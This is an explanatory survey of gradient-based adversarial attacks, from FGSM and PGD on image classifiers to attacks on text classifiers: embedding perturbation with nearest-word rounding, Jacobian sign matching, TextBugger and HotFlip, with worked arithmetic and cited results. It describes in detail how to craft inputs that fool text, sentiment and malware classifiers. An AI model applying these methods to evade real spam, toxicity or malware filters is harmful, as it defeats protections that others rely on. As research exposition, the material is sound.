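# Gradient-based adversarial attacks beyond images: language models and reinforcement-learning policies

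## How gradient-sign attacks work on images, and what they assume

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is called a perturbation. In the best-known cases, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had named the object correctly now misidentifies it. Gradient-based attacks find such perturbations using the same kind of derivatives that engineers compute to train the model. Researchers developed these attacks largely on image classifiers and have since applied them to language models, which take text as input, and to reinforcement-learning policies, which choose actions in a game or a control task.

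Evasion attacks predate deep learning: by 2004 spammers could get past simple text filters by adding innocent words to their messages. For deep neural networks, the usual starting point is the work of Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image that a network classified correctly, they used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. This was strange because random noise did much less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero.

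### Loss, gradient and the size of a change

The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the right answer y for an input x. Engineers train a network by computing how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each coordinate of the input, which gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, this gradient is a list of 10,000 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

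A norm constraint caps the size of the perturbation at ε, so the attacker can't simply swap in a different picture. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, chose ℓ∞ with digital storage in mind. An image stored at 8 bits per pixel discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when every pixel changes by less than that.

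Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has them. Without them, the attacker has to work from the target's outputs or from a substitute model, and the attack is called black-box.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is easiest to derive for a linear model, which scores an input x by the weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, which the attacker tries to make as large as possible while keeping every entry of η between −ε and ε. Since w·η is the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ, the attacker can maximise each term separately by setting ηᵢ to ε where wᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so with n input coordinates and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn.

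Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 pixels, or 10,000 inputs, the model's weights average 0.01 in absolute value, and ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel shifts the score by about 0.0001, and together they shift it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. If the score is the log-odds of a class, as in logistic regression, a shift of 1 can raise the model's confidence in that class from 38% to 62%, across the decision boundary.

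Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. Suppose each pixel is equally likely to move up or down by 0.01, and every weight has size 0.01. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift from the aligned perturbation.

A deep network is not a weighted sum of pixels. Close to a given input, though, its loss has a tangent plane, and Goodfellow and colleagues treated that plane as if it were the model. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is η·∇ₓJ, which has the same form as w·η, so the same argument yields

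x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes one gradient and takes one step, in which every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. This is the most damaging perturbation the ℓ∞ limit allows for logistic regression, but for a deeper model its effect depends on how well a linear approximation fits the loss. The formula uses the sign of the gradient because the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step for a linear loss points along the gradient itself, so more sensitive pixels move further, and under an ℓ1 limit the whole perturbation can go to the single most sensitive pixel. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label puts that label in place of y and takes a step that decreases the loss instead of increasing it.

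Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM in 2014 on networks that were tiny by present standards. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier (a single layer of weights whose scores become class probabilities) to 99.9%. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people can still read the digits without difficulty because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. To demonstrate an imperceptible change, they used GoogLeNet, a classifier of photographs, which changed its label for a picture at ε = 0.007.

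Training a maxout network on digits with random noise hardly reduced its vulnerability to FGSM. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% when the noise changed each pixel by plus or minus ε, and 90.4% when each change was drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs generated against the network as it trains, cut the error rate to 17.9%. Much of the gap arises because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so the noise used in training almost never points in the direction that does the damage.

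### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the success of so crude a method that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks and pictured adversarial examples as tiny pockets scattered through the space of images. Designers favour components such as the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, because networks built from them are easy to train. On their account, these networks are nearly linear functions of thousands of inputs, so the εmn arithmetic applies to them too.

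This explanation was attractive because it accounted for transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that examples built against one MNIST network made a second, smaller network err 20.3% of the time (6.6% in the other direction), while random noise of greater size caused no errors in either. It is hard to believe that tiny pockets would coincide in separately trained networks. On the linear view, models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and a perturbation also raises the second model's loss if its dot product with that model's gradient is positive. Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for this view. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misread an example made for the maxout network, they agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Transferability also lets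 a black-box attacker compute gradients on a substitute model and try the resulting example on the target.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the dimension argument. They pointed out that the shift w·η grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the score w·x that it has to overturn, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio between them doesn't change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, more than fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took perturbations that looked equally strong at both sizes. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier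 learns to ignore the left half, so moving a black-half image across the boundary requires turning that half grey and then white, at which point a person would change the label too.

Much of this disagreement depends on how far the terms of w·x cancel. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and so are their weights, so the score grows as fast as the attack's effect on it. When the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms have random signs and partly cancel, so the score grows only with the square root of n and high dimension favours the attacker. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, study this second case. They prove that in networks with random weights, a step along the gradient flips the output with probability approaching 1 as the network and its input grow, even though the step becomes vanishingly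 short relative to the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a related result for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Under mild conditions, a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and for a typical input x with d coordinates, its length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d. Both theorems concern networks before any training, so they show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned flawed patterns from data, but they don't establish how much of the vulnerability of trained networks has the same cause.

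A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and inside each region the output is exactly a linear function plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised an algorithm that finds every region boundary along the line between two images, and ran it on trained networks, from test images to their FGSM versions. The line crossed many regions, whereas on a strict reading of the linear explanation both ends should lie in the same one. It also tended to cross more regions than a random perturbation of the same size did. On one of their image sets, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, though for about a quarter of the lines it was 0.99 or less. Many regions could still share nearly the same slope, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the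 line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in input, which fits poorly with the theory that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. They are right about the strict version, but the attack itself needs much less. The loss rises as long as the step's dot product with the gradient is positive on average along the path, and a gradient with thousands of components can change a great deal while that product stays positive. Montanari and Wu's proof likewise requires only approximate linearity along the direction of the attack. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence against the explanation than against the method.

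Researchers still have no consensus on what causes adversarial examples (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but do not survive a small perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest another possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small synthetic networks in which they could control the overlap. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features converged. They describe superposition as sufficient but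 not necessary for vulnerability.

The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training made a toy model with 100 features drop exactly the 70 designed to be non-robust. But the design also made those features thirty times weaker than the rest, which partly determined the result in advance.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

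If the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to recompute it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the original image, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it, and takes a small step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the result lies outside the permitted set, the attacker moves it to the nearest permitted point. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attacker then repeats the process with a new gradient. Each step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π moves the result back to the permitted set. A single step of size ε from the original image is FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly.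 They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss.

The extra steps matter most against networks that have been trained on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier against PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attack was stronger with access to the network's weights. Seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when they computed the perturbations on the network itself, and to 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy. Networks trained against FGSM with a large ε overfitted to FGSM examples and had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 therefore measures resistance to FGSM and is a poor guide to resistance to stronger attacks.

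### From pixels to tokens and actions

A language model takes tokens of text as input instead of pixels. Each token is a character, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of real numbers that represents the token internally. After that lookup, the computation is largely the same differentiable arithmetic as in an image classifier.

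At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation of its environment, such as the current screen of a video game, and its policy is the function that turns the observation into an action. Many agents pick the action with the highest Q-value, which is the expected total future reward of taking that action in a given state and acting well afterwards. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode.

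### What the method assumes

The derivation of FGSM assumes that every coordinate of the input can change by any small amount. Adding 0.01 to a pixel in an image still gives an image, but no word lies a hundredth of the way from one word to another, so the assumption fails for text.

The formula also needs a differentiable loss and a known right answer, y, to measure the loss against. Image datasets supply a label for every picture, but policies come with no labelled right action for each observation, so an attacker has to find a substitute for y.

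The norm should also track what people notice. Tanay and Griffin call the ℓ∞ norm a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". It treats a change of ε to one corner pixel as equal to a change of ε to every pixel, though nobody would see the two as equal. Mądry and colleagues choose their set of permitted perturbations to approximate perceptual similarity, and leave better notions of similarity to future research. The approximation works only while ε is small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey that neither a classifier nor a person could label.

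Finally, the method assumes that the harm is complete once one output is wrong. This holds for a test set of images, where each image is scored separately and misreading one digit does not affect the next, so the error rate measures all the damage. But an agent that takes one wrong action in a game may lose all the reward it would have earned afterward, or it may recover on the next move and lose nothing.

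## Perturbing word embeddings and mapping the result back to words

Unlike a word itself, the numbers in its embedding can change by small amounts, and the loss has a gradient with respect to each of them. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore skip the embedding lookup and apply FGSM directly to a sentence's vectors, as if they were the pixels of an image. However, the words in a vocabulary occupy a finite number of points in the embedding space, and a step that moves every coordinate by ε almost always ends somewhere between them. The model can process the resulting vectors, but an attacker can't enter them as text because they don't correspond to words.

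Engineers who perturb embeddings inside their own model during training can use the perturbed vectors directly. Someone who can only submit text has to turn the vectors back into words, and the simplest way is to replace each one with the word whose embedding is nearest.

### Rounding to the nearest word

Suppose a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional embeddings, and a review contains the word "fine", whose embedding is (0, 0). If the loss gradient at that position is (−0.4, 0.6), FGSM uses only the signs, (−1, +1), and moves the vector to (−ε, ε).

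| Word | Embedding | Distance from (−0.1, 0.1) | Distance from (−0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| dull | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| poor | (−0.8, 0.9) | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.10 | 1.53 |

With ε = 0.1, the nearest word is still "fine", so the text doesn't change and the attack has no effect. With ε = 0.5, the nearest word is "dull". To first order, the perturbed vector raises the loss by 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5, but "dull" itself raises it by only (−0.3)(−0.4) + (0.1)(0.6) = 0.18. Rounding to the nearest word therefore removes almost two-thirds of the predicted increase.

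A perturbation δ brings the vector closer to a new word u than to the original word v when δ·(u − v) > ½‖u − v‖², meaning that it moves the vector more than halfway towards u. For "dull", this happens at ε = 0.125. Smaller values of ε leave the text unchanged, values from 0.125 to about 0.52 produce "dull", and larger values produce "poor". An attacker on images can adjust the size of the change gradually, whereas here increasing ε switches the text abruptly from one word to another.

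The procedure uses the gradient once, to choose a direction, and then selects a word by distance alone. At ε = 0.5, "poor" is only slightly further away than "dull" but would raise the estimated loss far more. This is why other attacks use the gradient to score the candidate words themselves.

### How much of the attack survives

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, measured how much rounding weakens an attack by testing the same classifiers on both the perturbed embeddings and the words nearest to them. They used GloVe, a public set of embeddings for about 2.2 million words, each with 300 coordinates ranging from roughly −5.2 to 5.0. They attacked convolutional networks that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and Reuters newswires into two or five topics.

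| Accuracy | Original text | Perturbed embeddings | Words, ε = 0.25 | Words, ε = 0.30 | Words, ε = 0.35 | Words, ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.87% | 12.13% | 67.70% | 40.74% | 19.90% | 13.34% |
| Reuters, two topics | 98.54% | 1.46% | 96.80% | 91.10% | 79.28% | 64.95% |
| Reuters, five topics | 87.01% | 11.28% | 84.62% | 79.49% | 71.62% | 58.80% |

Accuracy on the perturbed embeddings was the same at all four values of ε. On the two-class tasks, it equaled 100% minus the original accuracy, as it would if FGSM had reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones. The attack on the embeddings had therefore already reached its full effect at ε = 0.25, but rounding back to words removed most of that effect. Increasing ε restored nearly all of it on the film reviews but much less on the newswires.

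Gong and colleagues call the rounding step "a very strong denoising process". They relied on it to restore unimportant words, which they expected to receive less noise than important ones. But FGSM's steps are the same size in every coordinate, so every word vector in the review typically moves the same distance, ε√300, which is 4.3 at ε = 0.25 and 6.9 at ε = 0.40. Whether a word changes depends on whether another word lies close by in the direction of the step, so a word that the classifier hardly uses can change as easily as one that decides the label.

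They judged that two other methods produced better text. One adds noise in proportion to the gradient instead of its sign. The other, DeepFool, repeatedly estimates the shortest route across the classifier's decision boundary and stops just beyond it. An overshoot setting of about 1.02 is enough on images, but rounding to actual words would erase such a small margin in text, so they raised the setting to between 20 and 50. At the highest setting, DeepFool cut accuracy to 14.02% on the five-topic newswires, where FGSM's best result was 58.80%, but only to 64.16% on the film reviews.

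Some of the attacks changed very little text. DeepFool reversed the label of one film review by changing "sooooooo cliché" to "sooooooo TahitiNut". FGSM usually needed to change more. In a review that praised an old television film, it changed 9.3% of the words, turning "but still gives you an eerie feeling" into "but not gives you considered unnerving feeling". Words that are close in the embedding space can also differ in meaning. In another example, a score of 4/10 became 7/10, which changes the reviewer's verdict as well as the predicted label. Gong and colleagues give the share of changed words for individual samples but no average for each ε, so it is hard to tell how much of the text an attacker must change to bring accuracy down to 13.34%.

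Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, object that this method replaces every token with its nearest neighbour and so produces "word-salad outputs". This overstates the problem, because at least 80% of the words in the samples that Gong and colleagues printed had rounded back to themselves. Xu and colleagues still propose a sensible remedy, which is to replace words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable, and stop when the prediction changes. This limits how many words change, but it doesn't guarantee readable text, because the replacements can still be poorly chosen. In their tests, an attack called TYC, which they class as working this way, turned "unresonable and hard to deal with!" into "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with!".

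### Matching signs instead of distances

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already found a different way to use a gradient to choose a word. They attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. Its dictionary held 10,000 common words plus one entry for everything else, and each embedding had 128 coordinates.

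The attack starts from the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A recurrent network feeds its own state back into itself, and the ordinary chain rule cannot handle such a loop directly. Papernot and colleagues therefore unfold the loop, writing out one copy of the network for each word, which leaves a deep network without loops. In the simplest recurrent network, the state after word t is

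h⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(w h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + u x⁽ᵗ⁾ + b),

where φ is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, w is the weight on the previous state, and u is the weight on the current word. A change to the first word reaches the third state through the first two, so its derivative is φ′₃ · w · φ′₂ · w · φ′₁ · u, where φ′ₜ is the slope of φ at word t. An LSTM has more complicated units, which keep such products from vanishing or exploding over a long text, but the unfolding is the same. For each word and each class, the result is a vector of 128 derivatives. It gives the rate at which the score for that class rises as each coordinate of the word's embedding increases.

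The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the review x and record the predicted class, y.
2. Make a working copy of the review, x*.
3. If the classifier no longer assigns x* to class y, stop and return x*.
4. Otherwise, select a word i in x*.
5. Search the dictionary for the word z that minimises ‖sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J[i, y])‖, where x*[i] is the embedding of the current word and J[i, y] is its vector of derivatives for class y.
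6. Put z in place of word i and go back to line 3.

The order of subtraction in line 5 is easy to get wrong. The expression x*[i] − z is the old word minus the new one, so if its signs match those of the Jacobian, the move from the old word to the new one, z − x*[i], has the opposite signs. The swap therefore moves against the Jacobian and lowers the score for the current class, which in a two-class problem raises the probability of the other. FGSM moves with its gradient because it uses the gradient of the loss, which the attacker wants to increase.

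The four-word vocabulary shows the difference. Suppose the score for the current class falls wherever the loss rises, so the Jacobian for "fine" has signs (+, −). Subtracting "dull" from "fine" gives (0.3, −0.1), and subtracting "poor" gives (0.8, −0.9). Both have the same signs as the Jacobian, while subtracting "good" gives (−1.0, −0.2), which matches only in the second coordinate. If the subtraction were reversed, "good" would match better than "dull" or "poor", and swapping it in would make the classifier more confident in its original answer.

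The tie between "dull" and "poor" shows that sign matching does not take distance into account. Nearest-word rounding selects "dull" because it is close, but sign matching scores near and distant words equally if they lie in the same direction. Exact ties should be rare with 128 coordinates, but the winning word can be unrelated to the one it replaces. The method therefore has no counterpart to ε, and its only measure of a change's size is the number of words replaced.

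Papernot and colleagues reached an error rate of 100% by changing fairly few words, an average of 9.18 in reviews that averaged 71.06 words, or about 13% of the text. The error rate means little by itself, because the loop has no limit on the number of swaps and ends only when the label changes. They also measured the attack on the 2,000 reviews used to train the network. The classifier got all of those right before the attack, compared with 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had plainly overfitted, and the average of 9.18 may not hold for reviews it had never seen. A better choice of words to replace might also lower the average. Line 4 of the algorithm doesn't specify how to select a word, and as printed, the algorithm uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout instead of recomputing it after each swap.

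In one example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the classifier changed its prediction. A person would notice the broken grammar at once but still recognise a bad review. The paper leaves grammar to future work, and *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) attributes such errors to the search, which covers the entire dictionary and doesn't check whether a word fits the sentence.

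### Characters and binary features

Some models take characters as one-hot vectors instead of looking up word embeddings. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM directly to such vectors in a network that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The attack changed the classification of an entry on a Suzuki motorcycle from "Means of Transportation" to "Company", as intended, but it replaced the spaces and left the letters unchanged, so the text became "aisaaadualepurposecmotorcyclecmanufacturedabyaSuzuki".

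The arithmetic of one-hot vectors suggests why. A letter's vector has a 1 at its own entry and 0 elsewhere. After a step of ε, that entry is at least 1 − ε and no other entry exceeds ε, so the original letter still has the largest entry if ε is below 0.5. If ε is above 0.5 and the gradient lowers the original entry, all the entries that rose tie for largest, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. If the model encodes a space as a vector of zeros, however, even a tiny step makes some letter's entry the largest. The spaces in the Suzuki text all became a, b, c or e, as expected if the conversion back to text broke ties in alphabetical order.

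Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients, which produced "purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea". They then stopped adding the perturbation to the text and used gradients only to find influential phrases, around which they inserted, misspelled or removed words. Inserting the word "historic" into an entry about the Ugandan stock exchange changed its classification from "Company" to "Building".

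Rounding works much better when the inputs are binary. Malware detectors often represent a program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features it has, such as calls to particular system functions. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) let each entry take any value between 0 and 1 while they ran several FGSM steps, then rounded the result in one of two ways. Deterministic rounding uses a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, so a value of 0.7 becomes 1. Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each entry, uniformly between 0 and 1, so 0.7 becomes 1 with 70% probability. Both methods keep the program's original features at 1, because removing a feature might stop the malware from working. The attacker keeps the rounded version only if its loss is higher than the original's.

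The choice between the two seems to matter little to the attacker. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports identical scores for both, probably because repeated steps push most entries to 0 or 1 before any rounding. Al-Dujaili and colleagues did find a benefit for the defender, whose most effective adversarial training used the randomised version.

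Rounding works better for binary malware features than for words, although both are discrete. Every combination of added features is a permitted input, so rounding each entry separately always produces a permitted input. Words are far sparser. GloVe's vocabulary occupies 2.2 million points in a space where a grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁰ corners, or about 10⁹⁰. Also, nobody has to read a list of features, whereas people do read text. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) makes the same point about the web addresses that malware generates to contact its operators. Users never see these requests, so an adversarial address doesn't have to resemble the original. The paper still uses nearest-embedding rounding, with several distance measures.

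### Decoding from a learned space

An attacker can train a second network to turn perturbed vectors into text instead of searching for the nearest word. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) trained an encoder that compresses a whole news item into one vector, and a decoder that writes a text from it word by word. They applied FGSM to the vector with ε = 0.05 and decoded the result. The decoder can output only tokens from its vocabulary, and its text tends to read like news because it learned from news.

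The weakness is that the decoder doesn't reproduce its input even when the vector is unperturbed. A report about American cyclists winning medals in Athens came back as a story about Australian and Indian cricket, and one about sanctions on rebels in Burundi became a clash in Gaza. Both reconstructions kept the topic label but almost none of the original content. Sooksatra and colleagues therefore compare the adversarial text with the decoder's reconstruction from the unperturbed vector instead of the original article. By that standard, adding up the wrong labels for each topic gives success rates of about 15% for world news and 33% for science and technology news. Even these modest rates are hard to interpret, because a small ε limits how far the vector moves but not how much the decoded text changes, so a new label could sometimes be correct for the decoded text.

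### What the comparison with TextBugger measures

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct evidence that nearest-word rounding is weak. In *TEXTBUGGER*, they compared it with their own attack, TextBugger, on two sets of film reviews. The short reviews averaged 32 words and the IMDB reviews about 216. Bracketed figures in the table are the shares of words changed, which was always 10% for the random baseline.

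| Reviews and classifier | Random changes | FGSM with nearest-word search | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, logistic regression | 2.1% | 32.4% (4.3%) | 92.7% (6.1%) |
| Short, convolutional network | 1.5% | 25.7% (7.5%) | 85.1% (9.8%) |
| Short, LSTM | 1.8% | 25.0% (6.6%) | 80.2% (10.2%) |
| IMDB, logistic regression | 2.7% | 41.1% (8.7%) | 95.2% (4.9%) |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 1.3% | 36.2% (10.6%) | 90.5% (4.2%) |
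| IMDB, LSTM | 0.8% | 31.5% (9.0%) | 86.7% (6.9%) |

FGSM succeeded in 25.0% to 41.1% of cases and TextBugger in 80.2% to 95.2%. On a third dataset, of toxic comments, the ranges were 26.3% to 33.9% and 82.5% to 94.8%. The random baseline, which changed a tenth of the words, almost never succeeded, so even FGSM keeps much of the gradient's information when it maps the perturbed embeddings back to words.

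TextBugger also uses derivatives and outputs discrete text, so the gap probably isn't just a result of applying a continuous method to discrete text. It computes the Jacobian to rank the words by their influence on the predicted class, then works down the list. For each word, it generates five candidates, each with a different edit: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with a lookalike or one from an adjacent key, or replacing the whole word with a close neighbour in the embedding space. It runs the classifier on each candidate and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the right class. The attack ends when the label changes, or fails if the text drifts too far from the original on an automatic similarity measure.

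TextBugger therefore has several advantages over the FGSM baseline. It concentrates on influential words, whereas FGSM moves every word vector equally. It also measures the effect of each edit on the real classifier and continues until it succeeds, whereas the baseline takes one step, rounds, and never checks whether the rounded text still fools the model.

The misspellings may matter most. A classifier with a fixed dictionary maps any word it doesn't recognise to a single "unknown" vector, so writing "fo0lish" for "foolish" removes the word from the classifier's input while a person can still read it. Nearest-word search can't make such an edit, because it only returns words from the dictionary. Li and colleagues' tests on commercial services, where they had no access to gradients, provide some evidence that misspellings are important. Whole-word replacement was among the edits TextBugger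 chose least often in those tests. When they ran a spelling checker on the IMDB attacks first, the success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's service and to 32.2% against Microsoft's.

The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Li and colleagues don't report its ε, and Gong and colleagues' results depend heavily on that value. At ε = 0.40, Gong and colleagues reduced accuracy on IMDB from 87.87% to 13.34%, so at least 84.8% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly became errors. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 36.2% for the same method on the same dataset, also with GloVe embeddings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two convolutional networks differ in design and Gong and colleagues' attack may have changed many more words. But the gap is too wide to treat 36.2% as the limit of the method. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and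 Submodular Optimization* (2018) describes attacks through the embedding layer as efficient but says that they "suffer from poor success rate". That criticism is fairer to the one-step version with a modest ε than to gradient attacks on text in general.

Running the classifier on every candidate is practical for TextBugger because it considers only five edits per word. Testing every entry in a 10,000-word dictionary at each position of a 71-word review would take 710,000 classifier runs to choose a single swap.

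## Using the gradient to rank token swaps

An attacker can avoid nearly all of those 710,000 runs by using the gradient at the current text to predict how much each legal swap would raise the loss. Every candidate is already a real token, so this method needs no rounding, unlike moving a word's vector along the gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for classifiers that read text one character at a time.

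### A score for every swap

Suppose position i of a text holds token a. Swapping a for b changes its one-hot vector by −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 in every other place. The first-order estimate is the dot product of this change with the gradient, and only two terms are left:

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾.

The estimated change in loss from swapping one token for another is the gradient's entry for the new token minus its entry for the old one. One forward and one backward pass produce these entries for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including tokens that don't appear in the text, so the attacker can score all the swaps by subtraction.

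No real text has a one-hot entry of 0.01, but the derivative exists anyway. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, looking up a token's row in the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table, and multiplication is differentiable. The chain rule then leads to a second form of the estimate. If e(b) is the embedding of token b and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, the derivative for b's one-hot entry is e(b)·g. Subtracting the same quantity for a gives

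ΔJ ≈ (e(b) − e(a))·g.

In the four-word vocabulary, "fine" is at (0, 0) and g is (−0.4, 0.6). The estimate is 0.86 for "poor", 0.18 for "dull" and −0.28 for "good", so the attacker picks "poor". Nearest-word search at ε = 0.5 picked "dull" instead. Sign matching tied "poor" and "dull", but the estimate separates them because it depends on how far each word lies along the gradient.

Leaving out e(a)·g doesn't affect the ranking of swaps at a single position, because it is the same for every candidate, but it does matter when an attacker compares positions. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) adapts a method that alters images with repeated gradient-sign steps. It replaces each step with a table of scores for every word at every position, computed with one matrix multiplication. The swaps are meant to lower the training loss, so that a model trained on people's posts learns little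 from them. As printed, the score omits the current word's term even though the method ranks swaps across positions, so it can favour a position where the current word already lowers the loss almost as much as its replacement would. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) keeps both terms when it chooses a position and a token together, to make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

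### Several edits at once

A single flip can change a classifier's answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, the classifier's answer went from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. Most texts need more edits, so an attacker could make the best flip, recompute the gradient and repeat, but this greedy search can miss combinations of edits that work well together.

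HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising sequences of edits at each step. For each sequence, it computes a new gradient from the text as edited so far, scores every possible next edit, and adds that score to the sequence's total. It then keeps the b extended sequences with the best totals. Making r edits takes about br forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every edit by its actual loss would take about brL|V| evaluations for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| characters. For b = 10, r = 8, L = 200 and |V| = 96, HotFlip needs about 80 forward and 80 backward passes, while testing every edit would take about 1,536,000 evaluations.

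Insertions and deletions can be scored the same way because each amounts to a series of flips. Deleting the first letter of "ships" shifts the other letters left, so "s" becomes "h", "h" becomes "i", and so on, until the last letter becomes padding. That makes five flips, and the estimate for the deletion is the sum of their estimates. Longer series would otherwise tend to get larger totals because they have more terms, so HotFlip divides the total by √(2N), the Euclidean length of a change made of N flips.

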